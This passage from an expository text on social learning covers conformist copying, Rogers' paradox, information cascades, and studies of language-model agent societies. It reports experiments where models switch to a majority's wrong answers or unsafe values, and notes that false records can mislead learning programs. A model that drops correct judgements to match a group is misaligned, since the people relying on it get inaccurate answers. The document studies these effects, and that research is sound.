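
where *x* is the share of the group that chooses A. If *f* is 1, the learner copies in proportion, so an option that 60% of the group uses has a 60% chance. If *f* is 2, the chance rises to 69%, and this excess is what makes the copying conformist. Even a tiny excess matters in the long run. With *f* at 1.1, the chance is only 61%, but the option that starts out more common eventually takes over the whole group.

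A group can also converge without its members favouring the most common behaviour. In online programming contests that published every entry's score, entrants mostly copied the best entry, and according to *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*, the resulting agreement looked much like conformity. *Social learning may lead to population level conformity* (Eriksson, Cownden and Strimling, 2017) shows that a group can drift towards its most common behaviour even if each member learns from a single role model. *Pay-off-biased social learning underlies the diffusion of novel extractive foraging traditions* found that wild primates learning to open a new food strongly favoured methods with high payoffs and tended slightly to avoid the most common one. So when everyone in an office behaves alike, the program can't tell from that alone how they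 came to agree.

Success-biased copying needs outcomes that the learner can see and trust. *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions* (2026) notes that it filters out poor solutions well when payoffs are immediate and accurate, but more slowly when they are noisy or delayed. Conformist copying only requires the learner to see what others do, and it is most useful when many people have found out for themselves what works. It also suits conventions, where the majority's behaviour helps make an option right. If nearly everyone joins meetings at five past, the learner should plan for that, however the habit began. This reasoning doesn't apply to factual questions, such as which courier delivers on time.

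A learner can also combine copying with its own experience. *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* uses a weighted average:

P = (1 − σ) × P(own experience) + σ × P(copying)

Suppose the program's own results would lead it to phone clients 30% of the time, while 70% of its colleagues phone. With *f* at 2, conformist copying alone would make it phone 84% of the time. If σ is 0.4, it phones 52% of the time. Choosing σ is the hard part, because it should depend on how good each kind of evidence is.

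### When people copied a machine

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) tested how people choose whom to copy when they can see reliable scores. In the experiment, 1,155 people played a game in which each of ten moves through a network gained or lost points. Players who avoided losses could earn at most 2,000 points, while those who accepted three early losses of 50 points could reach moves worth 400 each and earn up to 2,650.

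The players formed 30 groups, each with five generations of eight. From the second generation on, each player saw the average scores of five members of the previous generation and picked one to learn from. In half the groups, three of the first eight players were programs that had found the better strategy by reinforcement learning. The researchers told the later players that some candidates might be machines, but not which ones.

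Overall, 86.7% of players chose the candidate with the highest score. In nine of the 15 groups that had started with programs, people used the better strategy in every later generation. The other six groups learned it but later stopped using it. Only one of the 600 people in the all-human groups discovered that strategy. The groups that had started with programs scored about 405 points more than the all-human groups in the generation that learned directly from the programs, and about 229 more in the last generation.

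Those scores were accurate averages over four rounds of the same kind of task the learner would face, and offices seldom have such good measures of performance. When Brinkmann and colleagues simulated very noisy rewards, or agents less sensitive to differences in performance, the better strategy did not spread or last.

### Why cheap copying may not help the group

Rogers (1988) showed in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* that a group with copiers doesn't necessarily do better than one without, even though copying saves effort. He imagined a species, the snerdwump, that lives in a changing environment. Some snerdwumps put effort into finding out which behaviour suits the current environment, while others copy a member of the previous generation, which takes little effort.

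*Model 18*, a tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, gives a numerical example. An individual learner has a 50% chance of finding the right behaviour, which is worth 1, and loses 0.2 by trying, so it gains 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 on average. A copier does not lose the 0.2, but it gets the right behaviour only if the member it copies had it and the environment has not changed since. The environment stays the same 90% of the time, so the first copier in a group of individual learners gains 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 on average.

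Because copying pays better, copiers spread. But they increasingly copy other copiers, whose information may be many generations old. If a share *s* of the group copies, the share with the right behaviour settles at

*q* = 0.5 × (1 − *s*) / (1 − 0.9*s*)

and each copier gains 0.9*q* on average. Copiers stop spreading when that gain has fallen to 0.3, which happens when 83% of the group copies. Only a third of the group then has the right behaviour, compared with half when nobody copied. The average gain is 0.3, exactly what it was before. This result is known as Rogers' paradox.

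*Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game* recounts an objection from Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two researchers on cultural evolution. They argued that copying's failure to raise a group's average fitness is no paradox if its only benefit is to save the effort of learning. According to *When does selection favor learning from the old?*, copying raises that average only if it makes individual learning more accurate or easier. The paper also found that the paradox persists when the model includes age groups. Besides saving effort, copying in the network game gave people a strategy that almost none of them could find alone.

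One solution is to copy first, check the result, and learn individually if the copied behaviour is wrong. Magnus Enquist and colleagues proposed this strategy, called critical social learning, in 2007. With the numbers from *Model 18*, a group of critical learners would have the right behaviour 91% of the time and gain about 0.87 on average, nearly three times as much as before. The calculation assumes that a learner notices a wrong behaviour immediately and that checking doesn't reduce its gain. A program can notice immediately that a meeting link doesn't open, but it may take months to find out that its curt emails annoy clients.

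A learner can also copy people who resemble it, since what works for them is more likely to work for it. *A demographic theory of similarity-biased social learning* (2026) models this and finds that the accuracy of the group's shared information can rise only to a limit, after which the paradox can return.

### Adding an AI system that learns from everyone

Many people now learn from language models, which are themselves trained on what a great many people have written. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) adds such a system to a simulated population of 1,000. At the end of each step, the simulation sets the AI system's accuracy to the population's average. Consulting the system carries no penalty, while learning individually carries a small one and often fails.

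In the long run, the population was right about 58% of the time, whether or not it had the AI system. As in Rogers' model, people who consulted the system stopped supplying the new information it needed. Making the system unavailable whenever people could expect to do better on their own greatly reduced their reliance on it but didn't change the long-run result.

What helped was checking the system's answer after getting it. In this version, a person who finds the answer wrong learns individually instead, so the chance of ending up with the right behaviour is

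1 − (1 − P(AI is right)) × (1 − P(own learning succeeds))

If the system is right 58% of the time and a person's own learning succeeds 63% of the time, a person who checks the system's answer and learns for themselves when it is wrong has an 84% chance of being right. This assumes that people recognise wrong answers. Checking helped less when the world changed very quickly.

Collins and colleagues also let the AI system learn directly from the world. This improved the population's knowledge a good deal when the system usually learned correctly, but when it often drew wrong conclusions, the population did worse unless people checked its answers.

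In a further simulation, each use of the system cut a person's chance of learning successfully on their own by a tenth, so seven uses cut it by more than half. The population then did worse than one that checked answers without losing skill. When people could also learn from one another, with a larger penalty but no loss of skill, they gradually shifted to human sources and the population stayed accurate. These simulations are far simpler than real people or AI systems, and the researchers chose the rate at which skill declined. But they suggest that a newcomer should keep practising on its own, as one of the Goal Cycle agents had to once it became dependent on experts.

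### A tournament of copying strategies

Rogers' model contains only a few possible strategies. To test many more, Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2010), in *Why Copy Others?*, held a computer tournament with a first prize of €10,000 and received 104 entries. The simulated world offered 100 behaviours. A few had high payoffs and most had low ones, and each payoff could change from one round to the next. In every round, an agent made one of three moves:

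- **Innovate.** It learned a random new behaviour and its exact payoff.
- **Observe.** It saw a behaviour that another agent was using, with a possibly inaccurate estimate of the payoff. Sometimes it picked up the wrong behaviour.
- **Exploit.** It used a behaviour it knew and collected the payoff.

Agents died at random. Agents with higher average payoffs were more likely to have offspring, which used the same strategy as their parent. A strategy's score was its share of the population near the end of the simulation. The strategies first competed in pairs, and the best ten then competed together under a range of conditions.

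Most existing theory predicted that a mixture of innovating and observing would win. Instead, the winner, *discountmachine*, learned almost entirely by observing. It also discounted old information. If a behaviour had a payoff *w* when the agent last saw it *i* rounds ago, the strategy estimated its current payoff as

*w*(1 − *p*)ⁱ + *m*(1 − (1 − *p*)ⁱ)

where *p* is the estimated chance that a payoff changes in any round and *m* is the average payoff of all behaviours. Suppose a behaviour paid 20 ten rounds ago and the average is 5. If payoffs change 5% of the time, the estimate is 14. If they change 20% of the time, it is only 6.6, so the old observation is worth little more than a guess. A scheduling program could treat last year's calendar in the same way.

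Agents with successful strategies also spent little time learning. They learned mostly when their payoffs dropped, which suggested that the world had changed, and otherwise used what they knew.

Observing took no less time than innovating in this tournament, and in the first stage 53% of observations taught the agent no new behaviour, mostly because it already knew the one it saw. Copying still won because other agents used the best behaviour they knew. If payoffs follow an exponential distribution, as they did here, the best of three random behaviours has an average payoff 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83 times that of a single random one. An agent that copies another who knows three behaviours therefore benefits from the other agent's selection. When the researchers removed this selection, copying did poorly. When they changed the strategy *discountmachine* so that it could only innovate, it came last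 among the ten finalists.

The result also depended on other agents innovating. Strategies that only copied did badly when every agent used them, unless copying errors introduced new behaviours. In general, the better a strategy did in the tournament, the lower the average payoff in a population that used only that strategy. A strategy can thus win by using other agents' discoveries while lowering the group's average payoff, which is close to Rogers' result. Among the ten finalists, though, populations that did more of their learning by copying had slightly higher average payoffs, while among poor strategies the relationship was strongly negative.

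Some of the tournament's other assumptions favour copying too. A behaviour that worked for one agent worked equally well for any other, unlike Tom's discounts, which earned him a bonus and cost the company money. No agent could deceive another by displaying a behaviour it knew to be bad. Agents also couldn't identify one another, so the tournament shows when copying is useful but not whom to copy.

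*The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (Miu, Rendell and colleagues, 2024) describes a second tournament, with 51 entries, in which agents could also spend a round improving a behaviour they knew. The two entrants behind *discountmachine* won again, with a strategy that improved behaviours only under certain conditions and stopped once it estimated that others had already improved them a great deal. When behaviours were already highly improved, a very simple strategy that copied one agent once and never learned again could beat the sophisticated ones, but it lost to them when behaviours were less improved. By this reasoning, the program could copy the office's long-established accounting procedure without much thought, but should be more careful with a habit that someone started last week.

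One version of the second tournament let agents choose whom to copy based on a candidate's age, total payoff, number of offspring, or how often others had copied it. Choosing by how often others had copied a candidate is risky if everyone does it, because past popularity can then make an agent more popular.

### When many agreeing sources are little evidence

Suppose the staff choose one after another between two couriers, Red and Blue, one of which is more reliable. Each person has a private hint, perhaps from a previous job, that points to the better courier 70% of the time. Everyone sees the earlier choices but not the hints behind them. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows their own hint.

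The first person follows their hint. So does the second, because if the two hints conflict, the evidence is balanced. Their choices therefore reveal both hints. If both chose Blue, the odds that Blue is better are

(0.7/0.3)² = 5.4 to 1

If the third person's hint favours Red, they divide these odds by 0.7/0.3, which still leaves 2.3 to 1 in favour of Blue, so they choose Blue. They would choose Blue with either hint, so later people can't infer the hint from the choice. The fourth person and everyone after them are therefore in the same position as the third. Economists call this an information cascade.

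If the first two people choose differently, their hints cancel out and the next two start afresh. In any such pair, both hints are right with probability 0.7² = 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.3² = 0.09. The group settles on a courier as soon as a pair agrees, so the probability that it settles on the wrong one is

0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 1 / (1 + (0.7/0.3)²) = 16%

This probability stays the same however many people join in. If 21 people each followed their own hint, the majority would be wrong less than 3% of the time. A newcomer who sees only the final choices can't tell the two situations apart, although they differ greatly as evidence:

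| Colleagues who all chose Blue | Odds for Blue if each followed a private hint | Odds for Blue if the later ones copied |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.4 to 1 | 5.4 to 1 |
| 5 | 69 to 1 | 5.4 to 1 |
| 10 | about 4,800 to 1 | 5.4 to 1 |

A cascade is also easy to overturn. If the program ran three trials of its own, each as reliable as one hint, and Red did better in all three, those trials would be stronger evidence than the choices of everyone in the office.

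*Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence* attributes the imitators' failure in Rogers' model to such cascades and compares them to a herd that stampedes because one animal was jumpy. The two problems are related, but a cascade can settle on the wrong courier even if neither courier changes, whereas Rogers' imitators go wrong because the environment changes.

Pooling many people's opinions works well only while people form those opinions independently, and people who rely on the pool stop doing so. *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable* proposes a solution in which people listen preferentially to original opinions. In its model, people also benefit from being listened to, which gives them a reason to differ. An unusual opinion is more likely to contain information the learner doesn't already have, though being unusual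 doesn't make it correct.

### How much weight to give each source

A learner can weigh sources most directly by their track records. If a source is right with probability *r*, its claim multiplies the odds that the claim is true by *r*/(1 − *r*). A colleague who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds by 9. Five colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, and who reach the same answer independently, together multiply them by 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6. The learner should therefore believe the first colleague if the other five disagree with them.

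The learner has to estimate *r* from past cases, and a short record can be misleading. A common correction is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. A source that was right both times it gave advice then gets 3/4, or 75%, while one that was right 45 times out of 50 gets 46/52, or 88%. The record also has to be about the right subject, since Lee may know the web shop well but not the customs of the accounts department. In Sarkar and colleagues' simulated village, this kind of weighting helped the newcomer work out which chieftain to follow.

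Multiplying odds in this way counts the same evidence several times if sources share an origin. For numerical estimates that are equally accurate, a standard formula shows how much this matters. If the errors of any two estimates have a correlation of ρ, then *n* of them are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.5, ten estimates are worth 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than two. Agents that run on the same language model are likely to share errors, and they may also conform to one another's answers. The program would often learn more from one differently informed source than from ten more copies of the same model.

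A program can discount records with a shared origin only if it can identify that origin. It can store each record's provenance, meaning who observed the case, when, and whether that person saw it or heard about it. If the staff had written down their hints about the couriers as well as their choices, later colleagues could have pooled the hints and escaped the cascade. Dates let a program discount old records, as *discountmachine* did. If a source proves unreliable, the program can also use provenance to find every rule it drew from that source's records, along with the cases those rules influenced, and re-evaluate them together.

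Some records may be false, by mistake or on purpose. Andrighetto and colleagues named lying as a problem that research on learning norms through communication had yet to address. A program that counts records is especially vulnerable, because a source that supplies a hundred records has as much influence as a hundred sources that supply one each. Counting independent sources instead, and limiting the weight of each, reduces the harm. This works only if the program can verify who supplied a record, rather than relying on a label that the source wrote.

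Testing a rule before adopting it protects against bad sources and cascades, and the simulations of critical learning suggest that the gains can be large. But the obvious way to test a prohibition is to break it, so the program could instead ask one colleague about a Friday meeting before inviting twelve. When a mistake would be serious, it should wait for confirmation from someone responsible.

A learner can also judge how others behave before deciding whether to trust them. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours* (Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin, 2023) describes Ethicaa, a 2016 design in which an agent has moral values and a ranked list of ethical principles. The agent chooses an action by applying the principles in order, discarding the actions each one rejects until one is left. It can also judge other agents' behaviour by its own values and principles.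 A long-term aim of the design is to turn these judgements into a measure of trust, but Chaput and colleagues report no test of whether this leads agents to trust the right sources.

The approach is appealing because an agent can't assume that those it works with share its ethics or have any. But an agent with mistaken values would trust those who share its mistakes. Good conduct is also different from knowledge. Priya may be scrupulously honest but wrong about the Friday rule, and a colleague who ignores the rule every week may be able to state it exactly.

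## What happens when agents learn mainly from one another?

So far, the newcomer in London has joined a group of people with customs of their own. Now suppose every department and client also has a scheduling program, and these programs arrange most meetings among themselves. Each program then learns mostly from what other programs did. Researchers have studied groups like this in simple games, in a simulated fishing village, and on social networks whose users are all language models.

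### When has a norm emerged?

Simulations usually count a norm as established once a set share of the population has adopted it. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) reports that researchers have set that share anywhere from 35% to 100%, so two studies can both report that a norm emerged while describing very different populations. A greeting used by 35% of a group may well be the clear favourite among ten options, but it is the less popular of two. Mukherjee and colleagues' standard for their drivers amounts to about 95% of them keeping to the same side of the road, assuming they meet at random.

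The share also doesn't show why agents behave alike. Anagnou and Salge propose three tests:

1. **Regularity.** Does behaviour become more uniform across the group?
2. **Social maintenance.** If agents lose the means to reward or punish one another, does the regularity disappear? If it persists, it counts only if the group maintained it earlier.
3. **Multiple outcomes.** If the group starts again under similar conditions, does it sometimes settle on something else?

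The morning calls to Tokyo fail the second test, because everyone would make them whatever their colleagues did. The third test rules out races. Trading firms cut the round trip for signals between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13 and then 8.5, because each firm lost money when a rival was faster. Every such market pushes firms towards the highest speed technology allows, so none could have settled on a slower one. Sharecropping contracts in India pass the third test, because villages with similar soil and rainfall divide the harvest differently, even though nearly everyone within a village divides it the same way.

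A convention can pass all three tests as well, since two people who fail to coordinate both lose by it.

### Agreeing on a name without a leader

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether language models can form a convention by themselves. It used the naming game, in which two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each group had 24 agents, all running on the same model. Each agent saw only its own last five interactions and wasn't told that it belonged to a group.

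Groups came to use a single letter with each of the four models tested. Three of the models needed about 15 rounds, and Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. Groups of 200 and groups that chose from 26 letters also reached agreement. When Llama 3.1 agents chose between two letters, those that matched in their first interaction repeated their letter 99.4% of the time, and those that failed to match switched 97.3% of the time.

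Groups settled on some letters far more often than others, even though all the letters were equally good, and the favourites differed between models. Individual preference explains part of this. When the list included the whole alphabet, groups always settled on A, which most agents chose from the start. But groups also favoured certain letters when single agents had no measurable preference.

Ashery and colleagues traced how this happened with Llama 3.1 and the letters Q and M. Agents chose M 50.8% of the time in their first interaction and 48.7% in their second, both indistinguishable from chance, but 56.3% in their third. The increase occurred because the model treated mirror-image histories differently. An agent that had played M against a partner's Q, and then Q against a partner's M, chose M next 84.8% of the time. An agent with the same history but the letters swapped chose Q only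 45.1% of the time. A developer who tested only the model's first choices would have found no bias.

The researchers then took groups that had fully settled on one letter and added agents that always used the other. The share of such agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% for Llama 3, or about one agent in a group of 48, to 67% for Llama 2. Llama 3.1 groups that started on their weaker letter switched without any such agents. In controlled experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%. Full adoption of a convention is therefore a poor guide to how stable it is.

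### Larger groups and stronger biases

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) ran the game with pairs of words, many of which describe people. In groups of 24, interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference that single agents already had, or create one where they had none. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Given "her" and "his", single agents had nearly identical preferences across four models, but groups running on Qwen and Phi-4 settled on "her", while those running on GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 settled on "his".

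Larger groups were also more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 63% of runs in the smallest groups shown, then 72%, 98% and 100% as the groups grew. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size varied from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Flint and colleagues studied such large groups by recording how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history, then simulating agents from those probabilities.

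Anagnou and Salge point out that the largest groups fail their third test. If a group settles on the same word in every trial, the outcome reflects tendencies the model acquired in training, not anything particular to the group's history. A company might find that two dozen scheduling programs settle on different customs in different trials, but that thousands of them always settle on the same one.

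### Can 1,000 agents agree?

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) describes an experiment in which agents, unlike those in the naming game, receive no points or other reward. Each agent starts with one of two meaningless options. One agent at a time sees what all the others currently choose and then chooses again. The agents have no memory, and nobody asks them to agree. The paper had just appeared in the journal *Science Advances* when news reports such as Öz (2026), *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, described the experiment in August 2026.

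For nine of the ten models, one formula described the choices well. If *m* is the share of agents that hold the first option minus the share that hold the second, an agent picks the first with probability

P = ½ [1 + tanh(β*m*)]

where β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. Suppose the group is split 60 to 40, so that *m* is 0.2. If β is 1, the agent joins the majority 60% of the time, which is copying in proportion. If β is 3, it does so 77% of the time. A β above 1 therefore amounts to conformist copying, and a small majority tends to grow. Below 1, majorities come and go.

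Complete agreement requires a higher β. When all *N* agents agree, an agent that chooses again breaks away with a probability of about e^(−2β). If each agent chooses again once, about *N*e^(−2β) of them break away. This number is below one only if β exceeds (ln *N*)/2, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

Most models followed the majority less strongly as the group grew, so each had a group size above which agreement became very unlikely. This limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did.

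Headlines overstate the evidence that 1,000 agents can reach agreement. De Marzo and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo only once at that size. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they inferred that such a group could agree because its β was still well above the threshold. The preprint also compares these sizes with the 150 to 300 people in a typical informal human group. But people hold groups together through relationships, language and institutions, as Öz notes, whereas these agents only read a list of choices.

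### Following the majority against the model's own leaning

Agreement on a meaningless option does no harm. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) replaced the meaningless options with 100 pairs of opposing opinions, mostly on political and social questions. They tested nine models and added the model's own leaning, *h*, to the formula:

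P = ½ [1 + tanh(β(*m* + *h*))]

If β is greater than 1 and the leaning is weak enough, a large majority can hold the group on the side that the model does not favour. The limit is

|*h*| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

When β is 2, this is 0.27. A model with that leaning picks its preferred side 74% of the time when the group is evenly divided, so even a fairly strong preference may not bring the group back to that side.

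The researchers tested this with groups of 50 agents running on Gemma 3 27B. Groups that started evenly divided over whether to classify people by the gender they identify with or by biological sex settled on self-identification. When 90% of the agents started in favor of biological sex, nearly every group stayed with that position. Groups choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels moved to renewables wherever they started. Across all the topics, a majority could keep the group on a position the model leaned against in more than 60% of cases for Gemma, about 60% for a small Gemini 2.5 model and about 30% for GPT-5 Mini.

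A temporary influence could also have a lasting effect. After the researchers added agents with fixed opinions, some groups shifted their opinions and did not shift back when those agents left. No agent remembered the earlier rounds, but each still saw the majority that those rounds had produced.

De Marzo and colleagues call these outcomes "collective misalignment", by which they mean that a group ends up on the opposite side from where it would have gone after an even start. That side isn't necessarily harmful or mistaken.

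Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, measured how far a majority moves more recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The experiment adapts a famous study from the 1950s, in which Solomon Asch had people compare the lengths of lines after actors had unanimously given a wrong answer. Here, a model first filled the blank in a sentence 100 times, which showed which words it used and how often. It then chose between two words, first alone and later after reading that other participants had all picked the one it had chosen less often. With ten other participants, the share of trials in which it chose their word rose as follows, averaged over six models:

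| The others' word, compared with the model's favourite | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Another word that the model often used itself | 49 |
| A word it never used, close in meaning | 30 |
| A word it never used, partly similar in meaning | 24 |
| A word it never used, with a very different meaning | 0 |

A single other participant raised the figure in the first row by 22 points, and going from five to ten participants made little difference. With ten, the rise in that row ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

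Several words could fit each sentence, so these figures are not error rates. But models also give up correct answers. Anagnou and Salge describe an experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which models read that everyone else had given the same wrong answer to a question the models had got right on their own. The models often switched, especially when the majority was large or they had been unsure. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) reports that follow-up work to the *Science Advances* study suggests models also conform to wrong answers and unsafe values.

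An unsure agent may reasonably treat other people's answers as evidence, but an experiment by Bito and colleagues, which Anagnou and Salge also describe, suggests that this only partly explains why agents conform. Six models voted on questions with no correct answer, and five of them conformed more when other people's approval would matter, for example when the ballot was named instead of secret. A vote among such agents could therefore look more unanimous than their separate judgements would.

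In Asch-style conformity tests, the other participants are usually just lines in a prompt. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), which studies whether conformity depends on who the others are, also runs only one model at a time. These tests measure how an agent responds to a majority, but not whether real agents would have formed that majority.

### Sharing a lake

Everyone gains from agreeing on a name, but when agents share a resource, each gains by taking more, and everyone loses if they all do. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, put language models in a village of ten people who fish from one lake. Each villager must eat a fixed amount of fish each day. The simulation ends when the fish run out or the first villager starves.

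The lake holds up to 300 fish. If *R* fish are left after the day's catch, the number the next day is

*R* + *rR*(1 − *R*/300)

where *r* is the growth rate. The stock grows fastest when the lake is half full. With *r* at 0.2, the harsh setting, it then gains 15 fish a day, or 1.5 per villager. With *r* at 0.6, the rich setting, it gains 45. The agents don't know this formula or how their effort translates into fish. They have to work out how much fishing the lake can bear from what happens to them and to the others.

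Each day, an agent does the following:

1. It chooses how hard to fish, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. It sees how hard each villager fished and how much each has accumulated, and may punish one of them by reducing that villager's total.
3. It revises its own strategy, written in a sentence or so, and proposes a policy for the village.
4. It votes on the proposals. Everyone sees the winning policy the next day.

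Gupta and colleagues tested seven models. Agents started with either an altruistic maxim, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", or a selfish one. Each combination of lake and starting maxims had ten runs of up to 50 days.

In the harsh setting, villages of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o lasted longer if they started out altruistic. Villages of smaller models collapsed early whatever their maxims. But few of the differences between models were statistically significant. In the rich setting, DeepSeek-R1 villages often survived to day 50 and lasted significantly longer than those of any other model. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o villages lasted about 30 days. Restraint did not always help in this setting, where some altruistic villages of smaller models fished so little that people starved despite a well-stocked lake.

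The policies the agents wrote give some idea of why the models differed. In the examples from the rich lake, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o agents both first recommended full effort. DeepSeek-R1 agents had cut the recommendation to 0.6 by day 10, while GPT-4o agents reached that level only around day 30. Later, DeepSeek-R1 agents cautiously raised the upper limit to 0.65 and added a common fund for villagers at risk of dying.

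To find out what made the villages last, the researchers removed parts of the simulation for three of the models. Villages where agents could not see others' results or vote lasted 16.2 days on average. Seeing others' results without voting barely helped, raising the average to 17.6 days. Voting without seeing others' results raised it to 27.1 days. In villages that had started out selfish, voting alone raised the average to 38.2 days and worked better than voting and seeing others' results together.

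Success-biased copying can do harm here because the villager who fishes hardest looks the most successful until the fish run out. Tom's discounts create a similar problem in the office. A shared policy lets agents consider what would happen if everyone fished that hard, but the benefit of voting depended on the model. With voting alone, GPT-4o villages lasted 16.7 days on average, compared with 32.3 for the other two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B.

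The experiment provides less evidence about punishment. Cooperation collapsed when Gupta and colleagues switched punishment off on day 15, but they tested this only with simple programmed agents instead of language models. In the settings they list, punishers also lose nothing by punishing, which removes the usual reason not to punish.

Models also differed in a game that Anagnou and Salge describe, in which agents decide how much to give one another and new agents learn from the more successful half of the previous generation. Over ten generations, giving increased among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and decreased among GPT-4o agents. Anagnou and Salge caution that researchers tell the agents in such games what to aim for, or at least how scoring works. The games therefore provide little evidence of what norms would form among agents with vaguer instructions, such as a purchasing program told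 to get a good deal while staying helpful to the supplier.

### Influence and similarity on AI-only social networks

All the users of Chirper.ai, a social network resembling X, are language-model agents. A person writes a short backstory for an agent, which then posts, replies and follows others by itself. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million posts by 32,000 of these agents from April 2023 to May 2024.

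Agents whose posts are alike might have influenced each other, or they might have connected because they were already alike, a tendency sociologists call homophily. Hashemi and Macy found homophily by comparing agents at the moment one began to follow the other. Agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow similar agents as chance would predict. They also tracked connected agents over time to look for influence, and found that the similarity of the agents' posts grew about sixfold in a year. Similarity also grew among 4,805 agents without a backstory, so similar backstories can't be the whole explanation.

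The growing similarity is consistent with influence but doesn't prove it. Two agents might both take up a topic that is popular across the whole site, or both change when the company updates the model behind them. This is the same confounding problem as with the phone calls and emails to clients.

A second study of the same site, Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026), *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*, used a method that deals with part of this problem. A language model scored how masculine or feminine each agent's language was in a given week. The researchers then modelled the change in agent *i*'s score from one week to the next as

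Δ*X* = φ × (its own last score) + γ × (average last score of those it follows) + α*ᵢ* + τ*ₜ* + error

The term α*ᵢ* accounts for lasting differences between agents, and τ*ₜ* accounts for anything that affected everyone in week *t*, such as a new model. A positive γ means agents moved towards those they followed. Fadaei and colleagues found evidence of both influence and homophily. The formula can't account for a cause that affects only one cluster of friends, so the researchers also ran a version designed to reduce bias from agents' choice of whom to follow.

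Moltbook is a newer and much larger site, with more than two million registered agents that post, comment and vote. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for influence there in two ways. First, they tested whether an agent's next ten posts moved closer to those of its previous ten with the most votes and away from those with the fewest. The posts shifted no more in that direction than they did with the votes shuffled at random. Second, they compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. On average, the later posts were no more similar to the post it had commented on than the earlier ones were, and the change was much the same when they substituted a random post from the same day. By these two measures, agents' votes and posts did not affect what other agents wrote next.

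*MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 Moltbook agents for a month, seems to contradict this. It found that after receiving many upvotes, agents posted more and their posts drifted from their declared personas. Agents also came to share the norms of the community they were posting in, and objected when others broke them. But the two studies measured different things. An agent's posts can drift from its persona without becoming more like the posts that won the most votes. A community norm, such as how to open a post, might barely affect an overall measure of similarity, although Li, Li and Zhou did check wording as well as meaning. On this evidence, Moltbook agents respond to one another in some ways, and votes may affect what they write, but agents don't seem to learn from votes which of their posts to imitate.

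The data from both sites are only observational. A platform could test influence more directly by giving extra upvotes to posts chosen at random and seeing what their authors wrote next. Because the choice would be random, neither homophily nor a popular topic could explain a difference between authors who received the extra votes and those who didn't.

### Norms that treat some agents worse than others

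An unfair norm can spread to the whole population, for example through reputation. In many models of cooperation, agents help those with a good reputation, and a shared rule determines how each act affects the reputation of the agent who did it. Under that rule, the same act may affect reputation differently depending on which groups the two agents belong to.

Suppose 70% of agents belong to group A and 30% to group B. Each agent has one chance to help a randomly chosen partner, at a loss of 1 to itself, and one chance to receive help worth 5. If the rule gives a bad reputation to anyone who refuses to help, everyone helps and gains 5 − 1 = 4. Now suppose members of A may refuse to help members of B without losing their reputation, but not the other way round. The average gains become

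group A: 5 − 0.7 = 4.3

group B: 0.3 × 5 − 1 = 0.5

The rule can last because members of B still do better by complying than by refusing everyone. An agent that never helps loses its reputation and gains 0. Group A gains very little from the change and group B loses almost everything, but measures of adoption and cooperation would both make the rule look like a success, since every agent follows it and 79% of encounters end in help.

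In *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) found that changing how the rules judge behaviour within and between groups could steer a two-group population towards either fair or unfair cooperation. When the majority refused to cooperate, the minority learned to refuse as well, but a minority's refusal did not have this effect on the majority. When agents learned by reinforcement, fewer rules led to fair cooperation than a mathematical analysis of stable outcomes had suggested. A designer therefore can't assume that learning agents will reach a fair outcome just because it has been shown to be possible.

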